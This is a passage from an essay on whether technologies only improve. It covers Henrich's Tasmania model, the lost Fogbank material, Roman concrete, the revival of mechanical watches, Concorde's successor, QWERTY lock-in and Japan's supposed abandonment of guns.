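In the model, a craft with a difficulty of 8 improves among 4,000 learners and decays among 800, while easier crafts improve in both groups. The model therefore predicts that a shrinking population will lose its hardest techniques and keep its simple ones. Variation in apprentices' mistakes also helps, because some errors will be improvements that others can copy. If all apprentices made the same mistakes, none would surpass the teacher.

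N is the number of people who can learn from one another, wherever they live. A village in regular contact with its neighbours may have a larger N than a remote island with a much bigger population.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the case of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By his account, the Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. The peoples on the Australian side of the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers.

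Archaeological finds suggest that the Tasmanians once had more kinds of tools. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 4,000 years ago, and then the bone tools disappear. Fish bones vanish from sites across the island around the same time, though the archaeologist Everett Bassett has argued that the fish came from the guts of butchered seals. Stone tools became somewhat finer. Henrich estimates that about 4,000 people lived on the island, of whom some 800 were available to learn any one craft. He assumes that they had the same mental abilities as everyone else and attributes the losses to their small population and isolation.

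The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the way they lived, so there was no failure to explain. Henrich had partly answered this in his original paper by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Tierra del Fuego is just as exposed to the sea and further from the equator, and its people hunted many of the same kinds of animal. They had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn bark canoes, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north. This makes it hard to argue that such tools are of no use on a cold coast. Read (2012) still held that neither the Tasmanian finds nor data on fishing gear from Oceania support the model.

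A more damaging objection is that the evidence establishes the loss of only one artefact, the bone point, as Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If that was the only loss, it is the reverse of what the model predicts. Henrich himself writes that the islanders "likely lost, or never developed" the other things on his list. Hides and nets rot, so archaeologists may never find out which it was.

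Vaesen and colleagues also reject the assumption that everyone copies the best practitioner. They cite fieldwork suggesting that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and simulations in which population size makes no difference if learners copy only a parent or the majority. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later in 2016, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that people usually learn from their parents first and then switch to someone better if they meet one. Aka foragers in Central Africa say they learned most skills from a parent, but young men still learn hunting from great elephant hunters.

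Henrich's side has the better argument on this point. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time, and a parent otherwise, the whole formula for the change in skill is multiplied by p. With p = 0.2, skill changes at a fifth of the speed, but the population threshold stays the same. Population size has no effect only if nobody ever learns from an outside expert. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, had already found that Henrich's model largely holds under more cautious assumptions.

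Other criticisms are harder to answer. Read and Andersson (2018) argue in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution* that the mechanism requires implausibly high levels of skill. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) show in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* that population matters much less if a technique counts as complex because its parts depend on one another, rather than simply because it is hard to copy.

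Comparisons between societies have not settled whether population size affects the complexity of tools. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only two found that it mattered. The support comes from farming and herding societies. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found richer and more complex toolkits in the larger of 40 such groups. In most of the studies that found no effect of population, environmental risk predicted how complex the tools were. Henrich and colleagues object that such studies use census figures, when the theory concerns the number of people who share information. The objection is fair, but hardly anyone has measured that number, which makes the theory difficult to test.

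### Testing the model with fishing nets

*Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes an experiment, published in 2013, in which a team led by the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex controlled the number of learners. The team divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and had them play a computer game. They watched demonstrations of how to draw a simple arrowhead, which earned little, and a complicated fishing net, which could earn more but was more likely to fail. In each of 15 rounds, a player drew one or the other, then saw his teammates' designs and scores. The groups of 8 and 16 did about equally well, and their final tools were as good as those in the demonstrations or better.

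*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. The disagreement was about groups that had lost the net because every player was drawing arrowheads by the last round. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) estimates that a lone player would have had an 80% chance of drawing an arrowhead in that round. If players chose independently, a pair would lose the net 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and a group of 16 only 3% of the time.

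| Group size | Number of groups | Groups that lost the net | Expected losses if players chose independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

Large groups kept the net mostly because they had more people who might go on drawing it. Individuals in large groups drew the net somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Derex replies that the theory expects group size to work mainly through this effect of numbers. That is reasonable, and the experiment supports the modest conclusion that a difficult craft is less likely to die out when more people practise it. It is much weaker evidence that each person learns the craft better in a large group.

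Other experiments have given mixed results on whether having more people to learn from helps. In one, described in *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, learners who could watch five people at tasks such as tying complex knots made much more progress over the generations than learners who could watch only one. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. The planes flew further over the generations only when each learner saw the work of a single predecessor, perhaps because studying several overloaded people's memory. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review, finds that improvements are more likely to accumulate with teaching or language, and in larger or partly connected groups.

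### Fogbank, the F-1 engine and Roman concrete

Industrial countries have millions of engineers, but the survival of a craft depends on how many people practise it, and specialisation can make that number very small.

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 to 1989. About a decade later the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank. In March 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the agency in charge had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Problems with Fogbank added $69 million to the programme's cost and delayed it by at least a year.

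Even after engineers had rebuilt the process, the material came out wrong. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead, later explained that one of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which a modern cleaning step removed. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered.

Fogbank also shows a gap in Wright's rule, which ties cost to the total number of units ever made. That total can never fall, so the rule does not account for lost knowledge. At Oak Ridge, the total stayed the same while the experience gained from making those units was lost.

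The F-1 engine is a milder case. Five of them lifted each Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, and they last flew in 1973. NASA kept the plans, despite a popular story that it lost them. But the welders and fitters adjusted each engine by hand and seldom wrote the adjustments down, so the plans leave out much of their work. In 2012 NASA engineers reconsidered the F-1 as the basis for a new booster. They took apart a stored engine and 3D-scanned its parts, and in January 2013 they fired one section, the gas generator that powers the fuel pumps. The company proposing a successor planned to redesign the engine for modern manufacturing and eliminate most of the handwork. NASA stayed with solid-fuel boosters, so nobody knows what a complete new F-1 would have cost.

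Roman concrete disappeared for much longer. Builders made it from lime, volcanic ash and rubble, and the dome of the Pantheon has stood for about 1,900 years. After the western empire collapsed, people there largely stopped building this way. Engineers did not work out how to make lime that hardens under water until the eighteenth century, and the recipes that followed differed from the Roman one. Modern researchers long attributed the white lumps in Roman concrete to careless mixing.

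In January 2023 a team led by Admir Masic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered another explanation for the durability of Roman concrete. The chemistry of its lime lumps suggested that the builders had added quicklime, which heats the mixture as it reacts with water. When water later seeps into a crack, it dissolves the lumps, and the dissolved lime hardens again and fills the gap. The team made concrete by this hot mixing, cracked it and ran water through it. The cracks sealed within two weeks, but water kept flowing through a sample made without quicklime. In December 2025 members of the team reported finding heaps of quicklime mixed dry with ash at a Pompeii building site that Vesuvius buried in AD 79.

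The Roman architect Vitruvius left a written account, but it describes lime that workers had already combined with water, so anyone following it would have missed the hot mixing. The practical loss is easy to exaggerate, though, because only the best Roman buildings survive. Modern steel-reinforced concrete spans distances that Roman builders could not attempt.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, asked whether people could forget how to make nuclear weapons. They distinguished explicit from tacit knowledge, in definitions quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store it and send it to strangers. Nobody has put tacit knowledge into words, and perhaps nobody can. People pass it to one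 another, mostly by working together.

The history of the first atomic bomb shows how easily experts overlook the tacit part of technical knowledge. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The physicists expected the hard part to be producing plutonium and enriched uranium. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

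MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. A later generation would have to reinvent much of the design, because copying the documents would not be enough. It would, however, have the published physics and know that such weapons work, which nobody knew for certain before July 1945. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet it took four years from the start of its crash programme in August 1945 to its first test. This is only weak evidence that documents do not remove the need for practice, because the country also had to find uranium and build reactors.

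Since the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, its laboratories have run something close to this experiment by accident. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) describes veterans trying to train a new generation to maintain devices that it cannot test. Even replacing an epoxy in an ageing weapon can frighten a design team. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, sees this erosion of tacit knowledge as an opportunity, because it would help make disarmament harder to undo.

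### Whether lost techniques come back

A defender of the ratchet premise can reply that these losses were local and that people recovered most of the lost knowledge. Inuit from Baffin Island reached the Polar Inuit in the 1860s and taught them to make kayaks and bows again. The W76 programme was eventually able to make Fogbank again. But the Polar Inuit had gone decades without kayaks and bows, and recovering Fogbank cost money.

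Recovering a lost skill also requires a source of knowledge. The Polar Inuit had neighbours who still knew the craft, and the Fogbank engineers had some records and modern chemistry. People without such sources may wait much longer. Henrich retells the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers's 1912 report on the Torres Islands, in the South Pacific, whose inhabitants had presumably arrived in seaworthy canoes. By the early twentieth century they had only flimsy bamboo catamarans, useless for fishing. People on the nearby Banks Islands had also lost the craft of canoe-building for a time and had begun to recover it, but their new canoes were still too crude for long voyages.

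The reply therefore supports only a weak version of the premise, that humanity as a whole rarely loses a useful technique for good. It doesn't support the stronger version, that each generation can count on the machines of the one before. The reply also fits the past better than the present. The Polar Inuit could relearn their crafts because separate communities practised them independently, but if a single plant makes something for the whole world and loses the technique, no other community can teach it again.

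Digital records now protect some kinds of technical knowledge almost perfectly. A computer program contains all its own instructions, and a copy of the file is identical to the original, so in Henrich's formula the copying loss falls to zero and a single learner is enough to preserve it. Much the same is true of a part that an automatic machine cuts or prints from a file, as long as the machine and the raw material stay the same.

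Records also help with manual skills if they show the work as well as the result. The players who could replay a net's construction step by step did better than those who saw only the finished net, and a video of a welder is more useful than a drawing of the weld. But a recording doesn't convey how the tool feels, and people must be able to interpret old files. Gusterson describes weapons scientists struggling to understand test data from the 1950s and 1960s and to adapt old computer codes to new uses.

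Fogbank is the hardest test because its makers did not know that an impurity in the raw material mattered, so they could not have written it down. Automatic logging of the composition of every batch might have helped by recording the impurity, but somebody would still have had to suspect that it was important.

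## Old designs that persist or return

A society can keep all its technical knowledge and still return to an older design, or never give it up. The clock is a good first test, because Butler's philosopher suggests that the "universal use of watches" might one day make clocks as extinct as the ichthyosaurs.

Watches did become universal, within about forty years. Britain imported 17 million watches between 1909 and 1913, almost one for every man in the country, according to Works in Progress' *Watch men* (2025), a history of the Swiss watch industry. Britain also imported 13 million clocks in those years. Clocks remained in use because everyone in a room can read a wall clock, but only one person can comfortably read a watch.

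The philosopher was right that timekeepers would shrink. The first quartz clock filled a room at Bell Labs in 1927, and in 1969 the Japanese firm Seiko sold a quartz wristwatch. That watch led to a much harder test of his argument, because it did the same job as mechanical watches, only better.

### The return of the mechanical watch

In a mechanical watch, an unwinding spring turns a set of gears, and a small swinging wheel lets them advance one tooth at a time. In a quartz watch, a battery makes a crystal vibrate 32,768 times a second, and a circuit halves that number fifteen times to produce one pulse a second. Even the finest mechanical watches drift by seconds a day, while a quartz watch drifts by a few seconds a month. A factory can now buy a basic quartz movement, the working part of the watch, for 60 cents.

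Seiko's first quartz watch cost $1,250, about as much as a small car. Ten years later its quartz watches sold for 2–3% of that. Swiss output fell from 96 million watches in 1974 to 45 million in 1983, and employment in the industry from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985. In 1983 the historian David Landes wrote that the quartz watch was more precise and cheaper, and was "bound to win out".

Landes was right about most of the market, but buyers returned to the older design. Raffaelli (2019), in *Technology Reemergence*, traced the recovery through archives and interviews. The Swiss share of world watch exports, by value, fell from 55% to about 30% within a decade, then returned to 55% by 2008, led by mechanical watches. Raffaelli argues that watchmakers, dealers and collectors changed what people bought a mechanical watch for, from precision to luxury.

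The watch brand Blancpain was an early example of the return to mechanical watches. Jean-Claude Biver and Jacques Piguet bought the dormant name in 1981 for 22,000 Swiss francs and advertised that there had never been a quartz Blancpain and never would be. Biver liked to repeat an Italian retailer's sales pitch that a lord does not need the exact time. By 1991 Blancpain's sales had reached 56 million francs.

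Cheap quartz watches helped keep the Swiss industry alive in the meantime. Engineers at the movement maker ETA designed a plastic quartz watch with 51 parts instead of the usual 91, which became the Swatch. Nicolas Hayek, who took charge of ETA's parent group in 1983, believed that a country that stopped making everyday watches would eventually lose the ability to make luxury ones. His reasoning resembles Henrich's on lost skills.

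The trade body's export table, FH's *Swiss watch exports* (2025), separates the two designs:

| Swiss wristwatch exports | Mechanical | Electronic |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 2018 | 7.5 million | 16.2 million |
| Number in 2024 | 5.4 million | 10.0 million |
| Value in 2018 | CHF 16.3 billion | CHF 3.6 billion |
| Value in 2024 | CHF 21.2 billion | CHF 3.6 billion |
| Average export price in 2024 | about CHF 3,950 | about CHF 360 |

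Mechanical watches made up 35% of Swiss watch exports by number in 2024 and 86% by value. Their revival has been in price, since the Swiss export fewer of them than in 2018. *Swiss Watch Industry 2026* (Faurote, 2026) reports that the industry as a whole exported 43% fewer watches in 2025 than in 2016, but their total value was 34% higher.

Total Swiss watch exports rose by 3.4% in the first ten months of 2026, to CHF 21.9 billion, according to cash.ch's *Schweizer Uhrenexporte im Oktober weiterhin im Aufwärtstrend* (2026). The growth looks better than it is because high American tariffs had depressed sales in the second half of 2025. Not all the demand comes from the rich. FH's *Swiss watch exports in the first half of 2026* (2026) records a 23.8% rise in the number of mechanical watches exported at prices below 500 francs.

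A defender of the ratchet premise, that machines only improve, can reply that the mechanical watch came back as jewellery and that quartz still keeps better time. That is true, but a design is better only for some purpose, and buyers can change the purpose after engineers have established which design performs best. If the defender chooses the purpose afterwards to suit whichever design sold, nothing could count against the premise.

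The premise that machines only improve needs a stricter definition before it can be tested. One design outclasses another if it costs no more and is at least as good in every respect that any user cares about. The premise would then be that people permanently abandon outclassed designs. Quartz watches never outclassed mechanical ones in this sense, because some buyers care about the gears.

### Cornets and Dollo's law

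The cornet, a compact relative of the trumpet, is an example of a machine reverting to an older design. *Erewhon* gives no such example. In the late nineteenth century most cornets had a "shepherd's crook", a deep bend in the tube where it leaves the valves. The design almost disappeared around 1900, apparently because the public wanted instruments that looked modern, not because another design played better. A century later, makers are producing it again.

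In about 1855 the Parisian maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell, the flared end of the tube, from the right of the valves to the left, which gave the player's left hand a better grip. Rivals copied the change, even on cheaper models that still had an older type of valve, so a buyer in the 1860s could get old and new designs in the same instrument.

In *Phylogenetics and Material Cultural Evolution* (2007), the biologists Tëmkin and Eldredge used the cornet to question a method that anthropologists had taken from biology. The method groups things by shared features and draws a family tree, assuming that similar things usually inherited their similarity from a common ancestor. That works well for most animals, whose lineages divide and rarely rejoin. But if a maker copies a rival's bell, the method places two unrelated instruments close together on the tree. The cornet's history looks more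 like a network, in which lineages join as well as divide.

Borrowing alone does not separate machines from living things, since bacteria exchange genes and many plants hybridise. Gray, Greenhill and Ross, who favour using these methods on culture, accept that cultural evolution "is often far from tree-like" but say the same of biological evolution. Machines differ more sharply from living things in that their lost forms can be revived. The last known passenger pigeon died in 1914, and no pigeon breeder could bring the species back, but a craftsman with an old cornet or a patent drawing can bring back the shepherd's crook bend.

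In the 1890s the Belgian palaeontologist Louis Dollo proposed that an organism never returns exactly to a state its ancestors had left. Modern biologists usually apply Dollo's law to complex organs, which a lineage does not regain in the same form once it has lost them. Whales, for example, returned to the sea but did not regain the gills of their fish ancestors.

A complex organ that has been lost rarely returns, because it depends on many genes. When the organ stops being useful, natural selection no longer removes mutations that damage those genes, and once several are broken, chance is extremely unlikely to repair them all. Marshall, Raff and Raff estimated in 1994 that a silenced gene could come back into use after up to about six million years, but almost never after more than ten million unless another function kept it intact.

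Lost traits sometimes return. The biologist John Wiens reported in 2011 that one South American tree frog has teeth in its lower jaw, which the ancestors of modern frogs had lost more than 200 million years earlier. Most frogs still have teeth in the upper jaw, so the genetic instructions for making teeth had survived. The shepherd's crook, a bend in a cornet's tubing, also returned because its design had survived, in old instruments and catalogues that makers could copy.

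Dollo's law describes how evolutionary losses are hard to reverse, so it is not a law of progress, though it is sometimes taken for one. A cave fish that has lost its eyes is unlikely to get them back, however useful they might become. Machines are largely free of this constraint as long as people keep the old designs on record.

### Old machines in heavy use

Some old designs stay in use long after newer ones appear. Edgerton (2006), in *The Shock of the Old*, argues that historians misunderstand technology because they focus on inventions and neglect what people use. His best-known example is the horse in the Second World War. The German army, famous for its tanks, owned about 590,000 horses in 1939 and assembled 625,000 for the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. At the beginning of 1945 it had 1.2 million. An infantry division needed about 5,000 horses to move its guns and supplies.

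German commanders knew that lorries were faster, but Germany had too few of them and too little oil and rubber, and a horse could eat what grew by the road. The lorry was better than the horse only for an army that could keep it supplied. A more motorised army could also lose. In France in 1940, the Germans drove out a British force that had given up horses almost entirely. The Germans' tanks did most to win the campaign, but most of their infantry followed on foot with horse-drawn wagons.

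Old designs persist just as often in peacetime. Edgerton notes that around 2000 the world made about 100 million bicycles a year, more than twice the number of cars. Bicycles are slower than cars, but that doesn't matter to people who can't afford a car.

In *What Technology Wants* (2010), the American writer Kevin Kelly claims that technologies almost never go extinct. To test this, he took a page of farm tools from the 1894–95 catalogue of Montgomery Ward, an American mail-order company, and found that every item was still sold new. He also cites an estimate that about 5,000 American hobbyists chip stone into more than a million arrowheads and spear points a year.

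One page of a catalogue is a small sample, and it lists only tools that were already successful enough to be included. Kelly's standard for survival is also very low, because he counts a technology as surviving if anyone, anywhere, still makes it. A technology can meet that standard and still vanish from a whole region, as kayaks did among the Polar Inuit. Others, including Roman concrete and Fogbank, were not made anywhere for a time.

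Kelly's claim is probably close to the truth for simple tools. It seems to support the ratchet premise, because it means that people rarely lose what they have invented. But if almost nothing goes extinct, inferior designs survive alongside better ones, and Butler's comparison with the ichthyosaurs fails. The history of the airliner also contradicts the weaker claim that the best machine available to a buyer never gets worse.

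### Concorde and supersonic flight in 2026

Concorde, an Anglo-French airliner, began carrying passengers in 1976. It cruised at up to Mach 2.02, about twice the speed of sound, and flew between New York and London in about three and a half hours. No airline has carried passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003, and the same flight now takes around seven hours.

The airlines withdrew Concorde because it lost money. According to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026), a seat cost several times as much as a first-class ticket, partly because the aircraft burned so much fuel, and most flights were half empty. A fatal crash in 2000 and the slump in air travel after the attacks of 11 September 2001 made matters worse. In early 2003 the manufacturer, Airbus, forecast maintenance costs £40 million higher than the airlines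 had projected, as FlightGlobal reported at the time. Noise had limited the market from the start, because the sonic boom prevented Concorde from flying at full speed over the United States or much of Europe. According to Blick's *Concorde-Erbe*, production ended in 1979 after only 16 aircraft.

Concorde was better than its rivals only in speed, and most passengers were not willing to pay for that. Ordinary jets kept getting cheaper to run, and far more people fly now than in 1976, so a defender of the ratchet premise can fairly say that air travel improved throughout if price is what counts. But passengers who would have paid for speed lost that option and got no equivalent.

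The knowledge behind Concorde survived, unlike that behind the Saturn V's engine. Air forces kept flying supersonic aircraft, and the drawings and several of the airliners still exist. But the business that could pay to use that knowledge disappeared. The American company Boom Supersonic, which is developing a successor called Overture, ran into this problem when it looked for an engine. Its partner Rolls-Royce withdrew in 2022, three other engine makers were not interested, and Boom decided to build its own.

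Boom first ran the core of the engine for Overture, its planned supersonic airliner, on 21 November 2026, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). Boom's small test aircraft, the XB-1, had broken the sound barrier in January 2025 with second-hand military engines. Airlines have placed 130 orders and pre-orders for Overture, which is to carry 60 to 80 people at about today's business-class fares. Boom officially planned to put it into service in 2029, but in October 2026 its chief executive admitted that it might be a year or two late. Experts cited by Blick expect it well into the 2030s.

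Overture will also be slower than Concorde. Boom plans a top speed of Mach 1.7, which would take passengers from New York to London in about four hours. Over land it would slow to between Mach 1.1 and 1.3, because at those speeds and in the right weather the atmosphere bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. NASA is testing a different method on its experimental X-59 jet, which first flew supersonic in 2026. The jet's long, thin nose is meant to turn the sonic boom into a quiet thump.

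In July 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed replacing its 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land with a noise limit (DLA Piper, *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States*, 2026). If everything goes to plan, supersonic passenger flight will return after a gap of nearly thirty years, at a lower speed than before and, Boom hopes, at a price that enough people will pay.

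### Lock-in

The older designs discussed so far survived or returned because somebody had a use for them. Economists also describe "lock-in", in which an inferior design can stay in general use simply because it got ahead early.

The standard example of an old design that persists is the QWERTY keyboard, which the American company Remington began selling on its typewriters in the 1870s. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) explains the layout as a way of reducing jams, which happened when a typist struck neighbouring type bars in quick succession. Later machines jammed far less, but by then typists had learned QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. In the 1930s August Dvorak, an American professor of education, patented a layout designed for speed. Hardly anyone switched to it, although David cites US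 Navy experiments in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

W. Brian Arthur, whose theory of how inventors combine components came up earlier, showed in general terms how this can happen. In the model of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) has users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between design A and design B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each user's benefit is

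benefit = value of the design to that user + r × (number of people already using it)

where r is the amount that each existing user adds for the next one. It is positive if, for example, a popular design is easier to get repaired or, under Wright's rule, cheaper to make.

Suppose that people who prefer A value it 4 units more than B, that people who prefer B value it 2 units more than A, and that r, the value each existing user adds to a design, is 0.1. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random with each arrival. If A ever gets 21 users ahead, its lead is worth 2.1 units, which outweighs the other group's 2-unit preference for B, and everyone chooses A from then on. If B ever gets 41 users ahead, everyone chooses B from then on. One of the two is certain to happen eventually.

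Users as a whole would be better off if everyone used A. But B has a 21 ÷ (21 + 41), or about 34%, chance of reaching its threshold first and winning, purely because of the order in which people arrive. After that, B's lead only grows, and so does the subsidy a government would have to pay to make a newcomer choose A.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the main example in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argue that the Navy experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak himself, then a naval officer, probably had a hand in them. In a 1956 test for the US government, ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. When they then trained alongside a group of QWERTY typists, the QWERTY typists improved more. Ergonomic studies put Dvorak's advantage at only about 2–6%. A typist who saved 4%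 on 20 hours of typing a week would need almost two and a half years to make up for 100 hours of retraining.

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that serious lock-in is common. If a better design is worth much more than the popular one, its owner can profit by offering early users a discount until it catches on. They accept that people may regret a choice in hindsight, but call it a market failure only if somebody could have known better at the time and corrected the mistake for less than it cost. They make a strong case about QWERTY. Arthur's model assumes that nobody owns either design, so nobody in it has a reason to offer the discount.

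Their argument defends markets but does little to support the ratchet premise. An economist may call it efficient to keep a slightly worse keyboard when switching costs more than it saves, but the worse design still remains in use. Railways provide a larger example from Butler's lifetime. In trials in 1845, locomotives on the Great Western Railway's seven-foot track outperformed those on the narrower track that most British companies used. The commissioners who ran the trials recommended the narrower track anyway, mainly because Britain already had about 1,900 miles of it and only 274 miles of the wider track. The Great Western converted its last seven-foot line to the narrower track in 1892.

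Wide track cost more to build, so it was not better than narrow track in every respect. But narrow track won because more miles of it had already been laid. The process that makes a popular machine cheaper and more useful also makes it harder to replace, and it works the same way for whichever machine became popular first.

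## Competition and attempts to give machines up

Butler's philosopher assumes that people with worse machines usually lose to rivals with better ones. He says the same of people who don't try hard enough to invent new machines, or who destroy machines without replacing them. But Victorian Britain could keep an inferior railway gauge because no rival gained much from the mistake.

The philosopher then urges his readers to neglect and destroy their machines without delay. By his own argument, a people that gives up machines on principle will suffer as much as one that neglects them out of laziness. Whether the first can keep to its decision depends on how much it loses and whether anyone can exploit the loss.

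### How rivalry selects machines

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the loss matters. Suppose that people who own 1% of a region's wealth adopt a new machine, and that their wealth then grows faster than everyone else's by a rate s each year. They catch up with the other 99% after

t = ln(99) ÷ s

years, where ln(99), the natural logarithm of 99, is about 4.6. With an advantage of 30% a year, the adopters draw level in about 15 years. With 3% it takes about 150 years, and with 1% about 460. The calculation ignores conquest, which can be much faster, and assumes that nobody changes sides. Even so, a country can evidently put up with a slight disadvantage for centuries, while a large one will catch up with it within a generation.

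The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave Butler's mechanism a modern form in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society by a logic of its own, whatever people want. Some writers of the 1960s to 1980s described technology almost as an independent agent. Later scholars, known as constructivists, studied in detail how engineers and users made decisions, and found people choosing at every step. Dafoe thinks both groups can be right, because a historian who studies one workshop will see choices, while one who compares civilisations over centuries will see trends that nobody chose.

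Competition for wealth and military power connects the two scales. Dafoe, by then working at the AI company Google DeepMind, explained how in a February 2025 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Once one group uses a machine to gain an advantage, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Opponents of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it, to which Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

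Wars are rare, which is partly why historians who study short periods miss the effect of competition. Dafoe borrows the idea of vicarious selection from a historian of aviation. Engineers test model wings in a wind tunnel, so that bad designs fail before anybody flies them. Similarly, governments and companies imagine defeat or bankruptcy and change course in advance, and a historian may then credit the change to their ideas alone.

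Rivalry can impose a machine on unwilling people only if the machine makes its users richer or stronger, not merely more comfortable, and somebody uses it for that purpose. The users must also be able to reach the people who refuse it and want something those people have. This can happen slowly. In Dafoe's example, taken from the historian Thomas Hughes, Britain long preferred small local power stations because they suited its taste for local government, until the cost became excessive and it built a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had created the grid in 1926.

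Statistical evidence also supports this. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that states adopt foreign technology partly to avoid attack or coercion. They found that, over two centuries, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among several states than when a few held most of it. However, the world has only one international system at a time, so it is hard to separate the effect of rivalry from the effects of other changes in the same decades.

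### The Erewhonian revolution

In the novel, the philosopher's remedy works but does terrible harm. The narrator learns that the Erewhonians once knew far more about machinery than the Europeans of his own day. The philosopher asked them to destroy every improvement of the previous 300 years and said he would have preferred 500. They settled on 271 years, just long enough to condemn a kind of mangle that the parties had argued over for several years. A mangle presses washing between rollers, and in Victorian England some poor women took in laundry to mangle to stay out of the workhouse.

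Then people who wanted the machines back started a civil war, which lasted for many years and is said to have killed half the population. The opponents of machinery used machines to win the war. Their advisers, the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion, insisted that they use every known improvement in the art of war, and they fought with both old and newly invented weapons. This fits the rule stated by Butler's philosopher, since an army that refused better weapons would probably have lost.

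The victors wiped out all opposition, wrecked the more complicated machines, and burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics. Illness is a crime in their country, so they outlawed invention through a legal fiction that treats it as typhus. When the narrator arrives about four or five hundred years later (he gives both figures), the people hunt with crossbows and use an old railway embankment as a road.

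About two hundred years before the narrator's visit, when feelings had cooled, antiquarians began to collect fragments of the machines and write treatises on what each had done. They studied them as an English antiquary might study flint arrowheads, with no thought of using them again. Ignorance therefore does not explain why Erewhon stays free of machines in its later centuries. That leaves law, custom and the mountain range as explanations. Butler mentions the lack of foreign enemies only when he describes a much earlier age, but none troubles the Erewhonians after the revolution either.

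The conditions that protect the Erewhonians end when the narrator arrives. He carries a watch, which the authorities put in a museum, and after his escape he tries to raise money for a company that would ship Erewhonians to the sugar plantations of Queensland. The Erewhonians were armed with crossbows and could not have done much to stop it.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

For years Japan seemed to be a real country that had given up a machine, as the Erewhonians did, but Japanese historians have rejected this account since the 1980s. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and remained almost entirely without them for more than two centuries. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018)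 describes how English-language writers on both sides of the American gun control debate took up the story.

The story leans heavily on the "sword hunt" of 1588, when the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons. The first article of his order covers swords, bows, spears and guns, but the second mentions only swords. Officials cared mostly about swords, because carrying them marked out the warrior class, and they let villagers keep guns to shoot boar and deer. Enomoto gives counts from the local records:

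| Place and year | Guns recorded |
|---|---|
| Parts of the Kumamoto domain, 1634 | 1,630 among villagers |
| The same parts of Kumamoto, 1641 | 2,173 among villagers |
| Matsumoto domain, 1687 | over 1,000 among villagers, 200 among warriors |
| Shiiba mountain villages, 1745 | 436 among 955 households |
| Shiiba mountain villages, 1836 | 586 |

In Kumamoto and Shiiba the numbers were rising during the period when, by Perrin's account, the gun had disappeared.

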